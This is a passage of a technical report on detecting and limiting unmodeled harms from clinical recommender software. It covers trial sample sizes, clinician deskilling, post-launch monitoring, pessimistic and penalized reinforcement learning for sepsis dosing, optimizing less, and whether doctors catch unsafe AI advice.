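Suppose a harm affects 1.0% of patients under usual care and 1.5% with the software. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction. If the two rates are p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. With these rates,

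n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 7,700,

or about 15,400 patients in all. The table applies the formula to other differences.

| Rate without the treatment or tool | Rate with it | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 41% (fatigue in PARSPORT) | 74% | 31 |
| 8.6% (deaths in the non-teaching hospitals) | 15.6% | 340 |
| 1.0% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.10% | 0.15% | 78,000 |

The PARSPORT trial revealed an unexpected side effect with only 94 patients because the side effect was common and the increase was very large. Most unmodeled harms will be less common and show smaller increases, so a trial of that size could miss them.

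Trials that randomize clusters need more patients, because those who share a doctor or ward tend to have similar outcomes. If each cluster has m patients and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients in the same cluster, the number needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 100 patients per clinician and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 1.99. The trial would then need about 15,400 patients per group instead of 7,700, and 154 clinicians to treat them. Adding patients for each clinician helps less and less, so recruiting more clinicians is usually better.

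A harm can be possible even if it never occurs in a trial. As a rule of thumb, when none of n patients has an event, the true rate could be as high as 3/n. For example, if none of 4,693 patients lost a finger, the true rate could be as high as 6 per 10,000.

Measuring many harms makes false alarms more likely. A trial that tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the software affects none of them. SCREEN limited the expected share of false alarms among its significant secondary results. With a stricter standard, however, a trial will miss more real harms, so researchers may prefer to treat an unexpected result as a reason to run another trial.

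### How few evaluations measure harm

Most evaluations of decision support measure whether clinicians changed what they did. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them, but only 11 of the 69 reported patient outcomes. Of those 11, seven found a benefit, two found no significant effect, one was the warfarin trial, and one found more infections after surgery.

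Lampe, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, found a similar pattern in 32 studies from primary and long-term care. All but one measured the process of care, such as the number of prescribing errors, while only 11 measured harm to patients. Nine of the 15 studies whose main outcome was a process found a significant effect, compared with one of the five whose main outcome was a harm. Better prescribing may not help patients much, but the studies may also have been too small to detect a reduction in harm, since far fewer patients suffer an injury than receive a doubtful prescription.

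AI trials often measure success in the same narrow way. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, reviewed 54 randomized trials and classed 40 as positive and only one as negative, based mainly on each trial's primary endpoint. They counted diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome, so a system that found more abnormalities could count as a success even if many of its patients then had needless surgery. These results are good evidence that AI tools often achieve what their designers aim for, but they provide little evidence about outcomes that the designers did not consider.

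### A harm that appears when the tool is off

Doctors who rely on a tool may lose some of their own skill. Comparing patients treated with and without the tool can fail to reveal this, and may even make the tool look better. Suppose doctors find precancerous growths in 28% of patients before an AI system is introduced. Later, they find them in 30% of patients with the system and 22% without it. A trial held at that point would show a gain of 8 percentage points from the system, although the detection rate with it is only 2 points higher than before it was introduced. When the system is down, the rate is 6 points lower than before.

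In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect at four Polish centers. The centers had begun using AI that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers counted only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centers introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5).

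The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the decline. The centers performed about three-quarters more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the result may not apply to beginners, who might lose less skill or never acquire it. Three months is too short to show whether the decline continues. The study is a reason to test for loss of skill but does not establish that AI causes it.

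A better test would randomize doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them work without it. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that some hospitals are already introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment.

### Monitoring after launch

A hospital that adopts a recommender soon treats more patients with it than most trials enroll, so it can find rarer harms. But everyone now receives the same kind of care, so there is no comparison group. If falls increase after launch, the cause could be the software, an older group of patients or slipperier floors.

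The hospital can keep a comparison group by hiding the recommendations for a random share of patients. If it hides them for 10%, it needs about 36,000 patients to detect a rise in harm from 1.0% to 1.5%, more than twice as many as with equal groups. A hospital with 12,000 suitable patients a year would need three years. Several hospitals could get an answer sooner by pooling their data, but they would also need to look at each hospital separately, because totals can mislead, as the deaths in the kidney-alert trial show.

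Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a hospital tests for a difference every month at the 5% level, using only that month's patients, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It needs a stricter threshold, or a method that combines evidence from month to month and accounts for repeated checks.

Hospitals can also ask staff to report problems. In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient-safety organization, opened its reporting network to errors involving AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A shared network can link cases that each hospital sees as isolated accidents.

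Incident reports work best for events with an obvious link to the software, such as a blocked order that delays a drug. They are much less useful when software makes a common event slightly more common. If falls rise from 40 to 51 per 1,000 patients, no single fall looks unusual, and a nurse has no reason to blame the program that chose the patient's blood-pressure drug. Report counts also don't account for how widely each product is used, so ten reports about one product and two about another may mean only that five times as many hospitals use the first.

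### What reporting standards and regulators require

CONSORT 2025, the main checklist for reports of randomized trials, asks researchers to explain how they defined and assessed harms and to list all harms or unintended events in each group. CONSORT-AI, an extension from 2020, asks them to analyze the AI system's errors or justify not doing so. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for small early studies with real patients, asks researchers to report how they looked for errors and risks to patient safety, and what they found.

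These standards make it harder to hide harms recorded in a trial, but they do not specify which harms researchers should record. A trial of the hypothetical clinic's software could report every adverse event in its database and still omit falls at home.

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA if a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. This duty doesn't cover decision support that meets the conditions in the FDA's 2026 guidance, because such software is not a device. The main safeguard is then the health professional's own review, which may prevent an obviously bad prescription. But a doctor could check the reasoning behind every recommendation and find it sound, yet have no way of noticing 11 extra falls per 1,000 patients.

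### Which methods can find which harms

The table compares the methods in this section with tests on past records. "New measurement" means measuring an outcome that hospitals do not normally record, such as falls at home.

| Method | Harm that hospitals already record | Harm that needs a new measurement | Rare harm | Loss of clinicians' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and calibration tests | Only if testers count it separately | No | No | No |
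| Off-policy evaluation | Yes, if doctors often gave the recommended treatment and confounding is small | No | Seldom | No |
| Expert review of disagreements | If reviewers can foresee it | If reviewers can foresee it | Only in a large sample | No |
| Silent running | Only harm from care that doctors already give | Only harm from care that doctors already give | Seldom | No |
| Trial that randomizes patients | Yes | Yes, if staff measure it | Only if the trial is very large | No, because the same clinicians treat both groups |
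| Trial that randomizes clinicians or wards | Yes, including some harm to other patients | Yes, if staff measure it | Needs even more patients | Yes, if all clinicians later work without the tool |
| Stepped-wedge trial | Yes, if the adjustment for time is right | Yes, if staff measure it | Needs even more patients | Only with added tests without the tool |
| Monitoring with a random comparison group | Yes | Yes, if staff measure it | After years of use or with pooled data | Possibly, if results without the tool get worse over time |
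| Incident reports | If someone suspects the software | If someone notices it and suspects the software | Yes, if the link is obvious | Seldom |

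## Designing recommenders to limit unmodeled harm

Designers can make a recommender safer without waiting years for a trial. The right change depends on the kind of error. Designers should rank options differently when the estimates are noisy, and they can add a known harm to the software as a rule or a penalty. The main defense against a harm that nobody has thought of is to optimize less.

### Ranking uncertain options by a lower bound

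Shrinkage leads to the best choices on average if the designers' prior is right. Pessimistic learning is a blunter correction that needs no prior. It scores each option by a lower bound, such as

estimate − k × standard error,

where the designers choose k. This would have changed the AI Clinician's recommendation that rested on six survivors. The recommended treatment had a higher raw survival rate than the doctors' usual choice, but its lower 95% bound is only about 61%, compared with 88%. A pessimistic program would therefore recommend the usual treatment.

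Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, point out that neural networks trained on past records tend to overrate treatments that doctors seldom or never gave. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used pessimistic method, adds a penalty to the training for each decision in the records:

α × [log Σₐ e^(Q(s, a)) − Q(s, a₀)].

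Here a₀ is the dose the doctor gave, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm depends mostly on the dose with the highest estimated value, so the penalty is large when the software's estimate for some other dose is far above its estimate for a₀. Tan and colleagues trained all their sepsis policies this way, so their comparisons do not show what the pessimism contributed.

Ranking by lower bounds can also hide a good treatment. In the earlier example of 20 equally good regimens, the one with only 36 patients comes first 43% of the time on raw estimates and about 5% of the time on lower bounds with k at 1.64. But if that regimen were really 3 mmHg better than the others, it would come first 84% of the time on raw estimates and only 32% of the time on lower bounds.

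Like shrinkage, a lower bound does not correct for confounding or take any account of falls.

### Limits and penalties for known harms

Once designers know of a harm, they can subtract a penalty from the score, as radiotherapy planners do with phantom structures, or set a limit that no recommendation may exceed. A penalty still permits the harm when the estimated benefit is large enough. A limit rules that out, but it also blocks treatment for the unusual patient who needs an exception.

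Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tested a penalty on a policy that changed vasopressor doses abruptly. A sudden increase can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and a sudden decrease can make blood pressure collapse. The researchers gave the software the change from the previous dose as an extra input. They also added this penalty to its training:

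λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0),

with doses in micrograms per kilogram per minute. They then looked for jumps between no vasopressor and the highest dose level in 2,160 patients.

| | Doctors | Original policy | Policy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one such jump | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.9%) |
| Share of time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated reward | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

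The safer policy gave up three-quarters of the estimated gain over doctors, although much of that gain may not have been real. The penalty also doesn't apply to a jump between the lowest nonzero dose level (0.04) and the highest (0.786), because the change is only 0.746. Jia and colleagues report that doses became much smoother overall, but not how often this jump occurred. A penalty that rose steadily with the size of the change would cover it.

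In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four kinds of unsafe decision and checked how often doctors and the AI Clinician made them. Blood pressures in the table are averages over a heartbeat, in mmHg.

| Unsafe decision | Times the situation arose | How often doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid when blood pressure is below 55 | 29,089 | 54% |
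| Highest vasopressor dose when blood pressure is above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid when blood pressure and pressure in the central veins are both low | 661 | 54% |
| Highest fluid dose when blood pressure is normal, pressure in the central veins is high and the patient has already retained over 10 litres | 9,409 | 37% |

The researchers then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, a figure they found by trial and error. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions, the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 and the retrained version recommended 18,929. That is 12% fewer than the doctors made but only 6% fewer than the original version recommended, whereas a limit would have blocked every unsafe recommendation.

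The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90, while the doctors' treatment scored 0. Festor and colleagues point out that some drop was inevitable, because the new reward subtracts points that the old one did not. The figures are also hard to believe. On the original AI Clinician's scale from −100 to 100, a value of 99.5 means that almost nobody dies, and 0 means that half of all patients do. These figures are therefore poor evidence that the added safety reduced the policy's performance only slightly.

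A strict limit might have been worse for some patients. Doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, and a patient with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure. Some patients who were dying may also have remained in the data. The four rules leave out other known dangers, such as giving large amounts of fluid to a patient with heart failure. The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressors more often, but the researchers did not test whether this would damage fingers, toes or the gut.

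Software can enforce a limit by replacing each forbidden dose with a permitted one. This is called shielding, and it enforces only the rules that designers have thought to write. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, used shielding to train a sepsis policy and calculated its exact results in a model built from about 17,000 patients' records. The policy achieved the highest survival possible in that model, but it based doses mainly on the patient's previous doses instead of their current condition, a weakness that standard evaluation would have missed.

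### Optimizing less when nobody knows the harm

The hypothetical clinic could pick at random among the five top-scoring regimens instead of always prescribing the first. The top five of 20 have average scores of about 1.87, 1.41, 1.13, 0.92 and 0.75 standard deviations, so a random choice among them averages 1.21. The table uses the earlier assumptions, including two extra falls a year per 1,000 patients for each extra mmHg of reduction.

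| | Always the top regimen | Random choice among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reduction in blood pressure | 5.6 mmHg | 3.6 mmHg |
| Extra falls a year per 1,000 patients | 11 | 7 |
| Net value if b is 0.5, as in the rows above | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Net value if b is 1.2 | −0.37 | −0.24 |
| Net value if harm is 0.3s² | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Net value if harm is 0.5s² | 0.12 | 0.40 |

When harm rises at a constant rate, choosing at random among the top five regimens reduces benefit and harm by the same 35%. This lowers the net value if b is below 1 and raises it if b is above 1, though in the second case a random choice among all 20 regimens would be better. The case for moderate caution is strongest when harm rises steeply near the top of the ranking, as in the last row, where choosing at random among the top five more than triples the net value.

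Randomizing also gives the clinic a comparison group. If one of the five regimens causes many more falls than the others, the clinic can detect this from its fall records, because patients were assigned to regimens at random.

### Staying close to what doctors do

Designers can also limit how far recommendations depart from current practice. One common method subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the new policy and the old one. The best policy under that penalty recommends each option with a probability proportional to

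p × e^(s/λ),

where p is how often doctors choose the option, s is its score and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose doctors prescribe regimen A to 30% of patients and regimen B to 0.1%, and B scores 2 points higher. With λ at 1, the software recommends B once for every 41 times it recommends A, up from once in 300. With λ at 0.25, it recommends B ten times as often as A. It never recommends an option that doctors never use, whatever the score. As the insulin simulations of Laidlaw and colleagues showed, the penalty should cover unusual patient states as well as unusual doses.

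Past practice is a useful guide when doctors have information that the software lacks. A program that stayed close to past practice would have kept recommending intensive care for pneumonia patients with asthma. But it would also have kept recommending less care for Black patients than for equally ill white patients.

### Offering several options, or none

Liu and colleagues designed sepsis software that shows doctors a range of doses. They repeated the learning process 100 times on random samples of patients and accepted every dose whose estimated value was not significantly below the best. The software also marks doses that doctors never gave to similar patients. It rejected 69.9% of the doses doctors had chosen.

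The accepted ranges are probably too narrow. The statistical test treats the 100 repetitions as independent evidence, so it can reject a dose that is less than one standard error below the best. With more repetitions, the test would reject more doses even if no patients were added. Repeating the process also cannot reveal bias in the records, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

Widening the choice sacrifices little benefit when the data can't separate the options. If the 20 regimens' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 mmHg and each estimate has a standard error of 3 mmHg, choosing at random among the top five instead of taking the top-ranked regimen loses about 0.2 mmHg on average. If the standard deviation is 3 mmHg and the estimates are exact, the average loss is 2 mmHg.

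A clinician may be able to choose better than at random. Suppose regimens also differ in fall risk for reasons unrelated to their scores, with a standard deviation of five falls per 1,000 patients. A clinician who knew which of the five regimens was safest in this respect would prevent about six falls per 1,000 patients compared with choosing at random.

Designers can set the software to recommend a treatment only if enough similar patients have received it. The original AI Clinician required just five past uses, which was too few to exclude the treatment that six patients had received and all six had survived. With so few patients, the true mortality could still be as high as 39%. Ruling out mortality above 10% would take 29 patients, all of whom survived. A higher minimum would protect patients from recommendations based on so little data, but people with rare conditions would get fewer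 recommendations.

### Revising the objective

If the clinic discovers that its highest-scoring regimens cause falls, including falls in the ranking can work much better than optimizing less. In the earlier case, b is 1.2 because harm has a correlation of 0.6 with the score and twice its spread. Choosing among the top five regimens by score still leaves patients worse off than choosing randomly among all 20. If the clinic knew every regimen's fall rate and ranked the regimens by benefit minus harm, the best of the 20 would have a net value of about 3.0. Most of the variation in harm is unrelated to blood pressure, so some regimens are much safer than expected from their scores.

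Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly updating a proxy can keep it useful even if it never includes every feature at once. At each review, people choose the features with the highest current sensitivity, and the software optimizes those features until the next review.

Neth's example with features x and y shows why this works. Suppose x starts at 1 and y at 4, so a unit of the resource spent on x adds eight times as much value as one spent on y. The proxy therefore counts only x.

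| | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Spare resource used up | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Both features equally sensitive | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Proxy never updated | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

A review at the third row would stop the software at the best possible state. Without one, the software would continue until the true value was lower than at the start.

The proof assumes that the software reduces a feature the proxy ignores only to improve one it includes. Without that assumption, the software might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the only sure protection is to switch it off at once. The changes it makes between reviews must also be small. Most importantly, the reviewers must know how much every feature matters, including those the proxy ignores. The method therefore suits known harms that are hard to include all at once, but not harms nobody has noticed.

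Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider software that keeps every ignored feature constant. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain. They concede that keeping these features constant is difficult when there are many of them and some are unknown.

Tan and colleagues' sepsis reward, learned from discharge summaries, can reflect harms that its designers never listed. If a summary describes an amputation, the language model can give that patient's course a lower rating even though nobody wrote a rule about amputations. The researchers turned the ratings into pairs of patients, one with a better course than the other, and trained the reward to reproduce the order. In the basic formula, the probability that patient i did better than patient j is

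e^(Rᵢ) / (e^(Rᵢ) + e^(Rⱼ)),

where R is a patient's total reward. A lead of 2 points gives a probability of 88%.

In a check of 150 summaries, the language model agreed with clinicians about as closely as the clinicians agreed with each other. The new reward correlated with days free of organ support at 0.48, compared with 0.38 for a reward based only on survival. The new reward's correlation with mortality was slightly weaker. Results were similar but less pronounced in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

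There is weaker evidence that the resulting policy is better. Tan and colleagues tested whether patients did worse when their treatment differed more from the recommended doses. Gottesman and colleagues had found that random treatment and no treatment both looked good in a similar comparison. Tan and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start and found no consistent pattern for a random policy. A policy of minimal treatment would have been a more revealing control, because the policy they were testing also favored less treatment for milder cases.

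### Whether clinicians catch unsafe advice

Many designs rely on the clinician as the final safeguard. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI system. Four of the recommendations were safe, and two were deliberately extreme.

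Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if we include cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A researcher playing a nurse persuaded two junior doctors to accept an unsafe dose they had first rejected.

These rates imply many false alarms when unsafe advice is rare. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would stop about 17 of them, along with 284 safe ones. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that doctors in a pilot agreed with the labels 93% of the time, so unclear labels probably explain only part of the false alarms. Doctors may also reject a safe dose because they prefer another safe one.

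The doctors in the simulation had no time pressure, and the unsafe doses were easy to recognize. Doctors may miss less obvious errors more often. In Agweyu and colleagues' review of a language-model assistant in Kenya, clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of 115 visits and partly adopted it in another 42. In 548 visits, a risk in the clinician's own notes remained despite the assistant's advice.

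Teaching physicians about AI does not fully solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received answers without errors.

Even when doctors see the outcomes, they may not notice that the software is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI system had labeled as highly or less sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, because in each group 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each result immediately.

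The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. On average, that would mean about 17 fewer recoveries per 100 patients in the second group. Afterwards, the physicians still rated the drug as more effective in the first group. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not realize it.

The physicians knew nothing about the patients beyond the label, so real doctors might do better. But real outcomes also take longer to appear and are harder to interpret.

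### When caution costs more than it protects

The main objection to these safeguards is that current practice also harms patients. A recommender that stays close to it will repeat its mistakes, and one that avoids rare treatments may miss a better one. Doctors can also do harm by distrusting good advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports that clinicians who initially disagreed with an AI diagnosis were right 95.9% of the time when they accepted it and 31.7% of the time when they rejected it. The rejected cases may have been harder. Still, across 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 of their own errors after seeing the AI's advice and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

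For the clinic with 20 regimens, we can calculate the cost of caution. If harm rises at a constant rate, choosing at random among the top five instead of taking the best costs

0.65 × (1 − b)

standard deviations of benefit. If the designers are unsure about b, they can use its average. Suppose they think there is a 95% chance that b is 0.2 and a 5% chance that uncounted harms are severe enough to make it 5. The average is then 0.44, and caution costs patients the equivalent of about 1.1 mmHg. It would protect them more than it costs only if the chance of severe harm were above about 17%.

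This calculation favors strong optimization for a well-studied drug class, where doctors have had decades to notice side effects. Caution is easier to justify when few patients have received a treatment or when harm could rise steeply at high scores. Caution also matters more when the harm is permanent, because changing the software later cannot undo it.

Caution can also be temporary. If the clinic chooses at random among the top five regimens and asks every patient about falls, it will eventually have enough data to include falls in the objective. It can then stop randomizing and recommend the regimen with the best balance of benefit and harm.
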